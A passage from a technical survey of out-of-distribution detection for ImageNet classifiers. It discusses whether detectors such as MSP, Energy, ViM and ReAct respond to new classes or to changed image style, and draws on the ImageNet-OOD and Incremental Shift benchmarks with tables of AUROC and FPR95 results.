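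The share of OOD inputs that are near hardly affects some comparisons between detectors. Using the group averages for ResNet-50, ReAct has a lower FPR95 than MSP unless more than 96% of the OOD inputs are near. The share matters a great deal for GEN and ViM. AUROC is weighted in the same way, and GEN has the higher AUROC only if more than about 38% of the OOD inputs are near. A user who knows only that both kinds occur can therefore choose between ReAct and MSP, but not between GEN and ViM.

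Reporting the worst dataset instead of the average avoids choosing weights, and it makes sense if someone might deliberately send the system the inputs it handles worst. But if MSP and ReAct are each judged by the worse of their two group results, MSP wins by one point, and a user who chose it for that reason would do 25 points worse on far-OOD images. The worst case also depends on which datasets the evaluator included, and it could easily be the one with the most labelling errors. With EVA02-L, contaminated sets such as Species and IN1k-OOD have a higher FPR95 than NINCO.

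Reporting results separately lets readers weight the datasets themselves and ignore any with bad labels. It also makes it easier to advertise the one comparison a method wins. In *RankOOD*, Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025) report that their detector came second on near-OOD data and third on far-OOD data on average, in a comparison with 34 others. In the abstract, they instead highlight a 4.3% reduction in FPR95 on a single near-OOD benchmark, where the method came first. Both statements can be true, and a full table lets readers see how.

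Such a table is most useful if it shows one detector, with the same settings, on every dataset. Picking the best of 21 detectors for each row, as in the EVA02-L comparison, is a fair way to measure how hard the datasets are. But deploying ViM for plants, NNGuide for scenes and Mahalanobis++ for everything else would require knowing the kind of image before choosing the detector.

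## Whether detectors respond to new classes or to changed image style

The four-set benchmark is meant to test whether a detector rejects new classes, but its images differ from ImageNet in other ways too. The plants in iNaturalist are mostly close-ups, SUN and Places mostly show wide outdoor views, and in many Textures images a single surface fills the frame. A detector could get a low FPR95 by responding to any of these differences. If "style" stands for everything about an image apart from the class it shows, the available test images fall into four groups:

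| | Style of ImageNet | Different style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known class | ImageNet validation set | ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch |
| New class | ImageNet-OOD | iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures |

The conventional evaluation compares the top left cell with the bottom right one. A detector that responded only to class, or only to style, could get an FPR95 of zero on this comparison. Wang and colleagues make the same point about Places, where both shifts occur at once. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), detectors intended to find new classes had mostly relied on style, which works well when all the OOD images are far from the training data.

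The images in the other two cells can show whether a detector responds to new classes or to changed image style. Several collections of altered images already existed, but clean images of new classes in ImageNet's style were harder to find.

### How ImageNet-OOD keeps the style fixed

Yang and colleagues took their images from ImageNet-21K, which used the same collection process as ImageNet-1K. They removed the ImageNet-1K classes and every category above or below one of them in WordNet, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the ImageNet-1K class "ice cream". They also set out to remove everything under "organism", because WordNet's categories for living things are inconsistent.

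Another rule deals with classes that are new only in a narrow sense. A classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may have learned to tell animals from vehicles, so a cat could count as an unusual-looking animal instead of a new class. When selecting OOD classes, Yang and colleagues therefore replaced each ImageNet class with a broader category that still separates it from the other classes.

The researchers did the rest by hand. Comparing the 5,074 remaining candidates with all 1,000 ImageNet classes would have meant checking about five million pairs, so they checked only classes with the same direct parent in WordNet, such as "microwave" and "coffee maker", which left 13,831 pairs. They dropped classes that people can't reliably tell from an ImageNet class, such as the viola, which looks like a violin. They also dropped "aqualung", because nearly all its pictures show a scuba diver. Finally,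 they inspected the 1,000 images closest to the ImageNet validation set. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes, including toothbrushes, drawbridges and fried eggs.

### Nine detectors on 13 networks

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives the average AUROC. The ID images are the ImageNet validation set in the first two columns of results and the renditions in ImageNet-R in the last column.

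| Detector | ImageNet vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs ImageNet-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 36.3% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% |
| KNN | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% |
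| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 35.0% |

Max-Cosine compares the direction of an image's feature vector with the direction of each class's weight vector. ASH-B is the variant of ASH that sets all activations left after pruning to one constant.

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beats it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM only matches MSP, ASH-B is slightly worse, and no detector beats MSP by more than 0.9 points. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to image style. Among the images on which the detectors disagreed most with MSP, they found that ViM tends to reject pictures that look like textures and ASH-B those that look like text. Such pictures are more common in OpenImage-O than in ImageNet-OOD.

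However, ImageNet-OOD's classes are also closer in meaning to the known ones (a coffee maker is similar to a microwave, for example), and gains over MSP were also small on OpenOOD's near-OOD sets. So we can't tell from the first two columns how much of the lost advantage is due to style.

The last column is better evidence, because the known classes have the unfamiliar style and the new classes have the familiar one. All nine detectors are below 50%, so each gives the new class the higher score more often than not. ViM scores a rendition of a known class above a photograph of a new one only 36% of the time, while MSP is close to chance.

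A possible objection is that classifiers get most of ImageNet-R wrong, so low scores there might be deserved. Yang and colleagues answer it by counting only correctly classified images. They set each threshold so that the detector rejects 75% of ImageNet-OOD, then measured how many correct answers it also rejects:

| Detector | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
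| MSP | 18.0% | 41.9% | 53.6% |
| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 58.7% | 65.6% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 61.2% | 67.4% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 68.0% | 73.5% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 68.8% | 85.3% |

MSP and Energy perform about equally well on ordinary photographs. But on ImageNet-R, when both catch the same share of new classes, Energy rejects 61.2% of the correct answers and MSP rejects 41.9%. This is probably the most convincing result in the paper, because neither classification errors nor the nearness of the new classes can explain it.

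### Matched distances, a zoomed ostrich and untrained networks

The renditions in ImageNet-R might be further from ImageNet than the new-class photographs in ImageNet-OOD. To check this, Yang and colleagues measured each image's distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image, using features from a network trained without labels on a different dataset. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 subsets each by distance, computed each subset's AUROC against ImageNet, and fitted a straight line to the results for each dataset.

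At equal distance, Energy, ViM and ReAct detected ImageNet-R more easily than ImageNet-OOD. Extrapolated to a distance of zero, Energy's AUROC was 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD (95% confidence intervals). For MSP, the intervals overlapped. Energy's fitted lines for the two datasets also stayed apart over the measured range. However, the matching depends on the features used to measure distance. If a network places a cartoon dog close to a photographed one, the two datasets will look better matched than they are for the classifier.

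The paper also gives the example of an ostrich photograph from ImageNet, which a ResNet-50 classifies correctly with almost 100% confidence. MSP, Energy, ViM and ReAct all score it higher than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. After a moderate zoom, the classifier is still correct, with 98% confidence, but the photograph now scores higher than 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD with MSP, 83.7% with Energy, 61.6% with ViM and 61.4% with ReAct. The caption reports drops of 38.4% for ViM and 39.6% for ReAct, but the second looks like a misprint, since measuring from 100%, as for ViM, gives 38.6%. One photograph can't show how common such drops are.

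The third check uses five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned nothing about ImageNet, so Yang and colleagues argue that a detector should perform at chance. The detectors performed roughly at chance on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to score severely blurred images as OOD, and noisy images and renditions as ID. The ImageNet-OOD result suggests that the researchers succeeded in matching ImageNet's low-level statistics. The other results show that scores can depend on image style before any training, but they don't explain the behaviour of detectors on trained networks, which score renditions as OOD.

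### Where the small gains come from

AUROC can be split by whether the classifier is right about the ID image. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy,

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{incorrect}}$$

where the two terms on the right compare the OOD images with correctly and incorrectly classified ID images. On ImageNet-OOD, Yang and colleagues report:

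| Detector | Correct ID vs OOD | Incorrect ID vs OOD | Correct vs incorrect ID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 86.9% | 54.7% | 86.4% |
| Maximum logit | 86.3% | 61.8% | 77.7% |
| Energy | 85.4% | 62.4% | 76.2% |

For a classifier with 76% accuracy, roughly that of a standard ResNet-50, switching from MSP to the maximum logit makes performance 0.5 points worse on correctly classified images and 1.7 points better on misclassified ones. The improvement comes entirely from scoring misclassified images higher, and the maximum logit ranks new-class images no lower than MSP does.

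When Averly and Chao removed misclassified ID images from the four-set benchmark, GradNorm kept about a third of its lead over MSP. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that modern detectors improve on earlier benchmarks only by ignoring such images is therefore too strong for that benchmark.

### Grading images instead of sorting them

ImageNet-OOD keeps style nearly constant and divides classes into known and new. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead grade each image by how far it is from ImageNet-1K in class and in style. They compare the problem to the sorites paradox, in which nobody can say which grain of sand must be removed before a heap stops being a heap. Similarly, "African bush elephant" is a different label from ImageNet's "African elephant", but it is hard to say that a detector should reject an image of one.

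Long and colleagues' benchmark, Incremental Shift, uses CLIP, which places images and captions in a shared feature space. They wrote captions that combine a class with a style, then made variants that change only one of the two. From these captions they learned a rotation of the feature space that makes the first half of its dimensions vary mainly with class and the second half mainly with style, and they applied the same rotation to images. An image's class shift is its distance to nearby ImageNet-1K images in the first half, and its style shift is the distance in the second half. Combining eight levels of each shift gives 64 subsets of ImageNet-21K.

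Each subset then serves in turn as the OOD data for detectors on a ResNet-50. Two figures describe how the results change with the level. *Correlation* measures how closely they follow a straight line, with 1 or −1 for a perfect line and 0 for no linear trend. *Sensitivity* is the steepness of the fitted line. If $x_i$ is the result at level $i$ and $\bar{x}$ the average over $n$ levels,

$$\text{sensitivity} = \left| \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})\left(i - \frac{n+1}{2}\right)}{\sum_i \left(i - \frac{n+1}{2}\right)^2} \right|$$

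The table shows the sensitivity of FPR95 in percentage points per level, the direction of change, and the correlation in parentheses. The generated images come from a second test set, which Long and colleagues made by using an image generator to depict ImageNet-21K classes in 51 styles, such as watercolour and papercut.

| Detector | Class shift, ImageNet-21K | Style shift, ImageNet-21K | Class shift, generated | Style shift, generated |
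| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | −6.01 (−0.98) | +2.40 (0.97) | −4.36 (−0.94) | −0.62 (−0.37) |
| ODIN | −6.79 (−0.99) | +1.16 (0.82) | −7.96 (−0.99) | −1.82 (−0.94) |
| Mahalanobis | −2.95 (−1.00) | +1.61 (0.80) | −5.32 (−1.00) | −4.96 (−0.99) |
| GradNorm | −0.52 (−0.52) | +0.21 (0.27) | −2.24 (−0.88) | +0.42 (0.64) |
| ASH | −7.75 (−0.99) | +2.95 (0.94) | −8.12 (−0.99) | −1.77 (−0.97) |

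On ImageNet-21K, MSP's FPR95 falls almost linearly, by six points per level of class shift, or about 42 points from the first level to the eighth. More style shift makes detection slightly harder. Long and colleagues conclude that class shift is the main influence on most detectors, which seems to contradict Yang and colleagues.

The results on generated images resolve much of the conflict. ImageNet-21K consists mostly of ordinary photographs, so even its stronger style shifts are fairly mild, and Long and colleagues suggest that mild shifts only make the class harder to recognise. With strong styles such as papercuts, FPR95 falls as the style shift grows for four of the five detectors. Mahalanobis responds to style almost as strongly as to class. Detectors also tend to reject the strong, unfamiliar styles in ImageNet-R.

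The sizes of the class and style effects are not directly comparable. Each level is a distance interval that the researchers chose, and one level of class shift may not equal one level of style shift. They also count backgrounds such as beaches and snow as class, so "style" here covers less than it does in the contrast between a plant close-up and an ImageNet photograph.

GradNorm barely responds to new classes or to changed image style on ImageNet-21K. Long and colleagues suspect that it relies on low-level features that CLIP doesn't capture. When Yang and colleagues tested detectors on a single ResNet-50, GradNorm's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was 73.8%, below MSP's 79.2%. Some of GradNorm's large lead on the four-set benchmark may therefore come from something other than the new classes.

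### Why the line is partly a convention

If images can differ from the training data by any amount, someone has to decide how much difference makes an image OOD, and that decision affects how detectors rank. GradNorm had a higher mean AUROC than MSP across all of ImageNet-21K (70.1% vs. 68.0%), but a lower one on the subsets with larger class shifts (73.0% vs. 79.5%).

The distinction between class and style depends on the training classes. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) defines semantic content as the features that determine the correct label among the known classes. For a classifier of dogs and vehicles, the features that distinguish a cat from a dog don't affect the label, so a cat would count as a change of style. If the training data also had a cat class, those features would be semantic.

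The distinction between a new class and a change in image style is not arbitrary. A gasket is a new class for any practical purpose, while a slightly darker photograph of a dog only changes the style. In less clear cases, the answer depends on how finely the user needs the classifier to distinguish. For example, a zookeeper may want to separate two kinds of elephant that a tourist would call by one name.

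### One score for many kinds of change

A single score is also a poor guide to why an image is unusual. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2026) tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on five kinds of OOD data: butterflies, handwritten digits, mirrored images, images with black pixels, and images altered to fool a classifier. Mahalanobis separated ID from OOD images with an average AUROC of 84.2%, but a small network trained to identify the kind of OOD image from the Mahalanobis score was right only 49.6% of the time. With MSP, the figures were 82.6% and 37.6%.

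Combining the scores of all the detectors raised the accuracy to 70.8%, so the other scores contained much of the missing information. The finding applies less clearly to ImageNet, where most of the detectors had an AUROC near 50% and so also failed at the first step.

Jaziri and colleagues also prove that, for nearly any score, two different OOD populations can produce identical score distributions, so no test based on the score alone can tell them apart. This is because when different images receive the same score, one can change how often each occurs without changing the distribution of scores. The proof doesn't show that butterflies and mirrored images are such a pair.

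Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, go further and reject using a classifier trained only on known classes. Logit-based scores measure the classifier's uncertainty about which known class to choose, and feature-based scores measure how far an image's features are from those seen in training. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. The Mahalanobis method detected dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

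The opposite error occurs too. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so the classifier is rightly unsure of the label. Logit-based scores separated these images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 models, the average FPR95 of such scores was above 60%. (Another of the paper's examples is weaker. The scores were at chance on the "striped" images of Textures, but many of those show zebras.)

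Li and colleagues tested whether the features contain the necessary information by training a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, which a real detector could not do. Even with a very large DINOv2 network, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points below perfect. The features therefore contained the information for most images, but existing detectors used it poorly. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space improved Mahalanobis by more than ten points on average. But the best directions differed between datasets. On one transformer, those chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

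This bears on the confound because it means that success on textures and plants can depend on different features from success on new objects photographed in ImageNet's style. But the claim that the premise is "fundamentally flawed" goes too far, since an indirect measure can still be useful, as a thermometer is for detecting infections. In the comparison by Rozumnyi and colleagues, the best FPR95 with EVA02-L on ImageNet-OOD was 18.8%, even though the model's training data included ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images.

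### When sensitivity to style is useful

A detector that reacts to style isn't necessarily faulty. *DisCoPatch* (2025), like the work of Gabetni and colleagues, aims to detect changes in style, because even subtle changes in imaging conditions can sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy.

Li and colleagues point out that using a network's predictions to detect changes in image style conflicts with designers' efforts to keep those predictions stable when style changes. In one experiment, they trained a network to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of outliers. This improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on altered images by more than 10%.

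Style is also a poor clue to new classes when known and new objects share the same surroundings. On a foggy road, for example, every object looks unlike the training data, so a detector can't use the fog to tell which ones are new. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) studies streams of images in which a change in conditions, such as the weather, affects known and new objects at once. In this setting, detectors that rely on the training distribution dropped to an AUROC of around 0.5, which is chance level.

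The evidence from ImageNet-OOD also has limits. About 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are animals, but ImageNet-OOD contains no new animals. (Its published class list does include some other organisms despite the rule against them, such as okra, chickpeas, nurses and astronauts.) Small gains over MSP on kitchen appliances and tools don't show that the gains would be equally small for a biologist looking for new species. OpenOOD's near-OOD sets do contain animals, and the gains there were also small, which makes it less likely that the omission changed the result. All 13 networks were also convolutional, and detectors can behave very differently on transformers.

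It may also be impossible to separate style from class completely. Long and colleagues tested their two halves of the CLIP features by classifying ImageNet images with each. The class half gave 67.5% accuracy, close to the 70.1% of the full features. The style half, which ideally would contain no class information, gave 7.3%, well above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Class and style are also linked in the images themselves, because some things usually appear in particular settings or media. Of the 43,793 ImageNet-21K images with the largest style shift, 88% were also among those with the largest class shift.

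A test of new-class detection may be fair even if image style also changes from the training images, as long as it changes in the same way for known and new classes. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) takes this approach by aligning the styles of the ID and OOD images. If both groups consist of sketches, for example, a detector can't use the sketch style to tell them apart.
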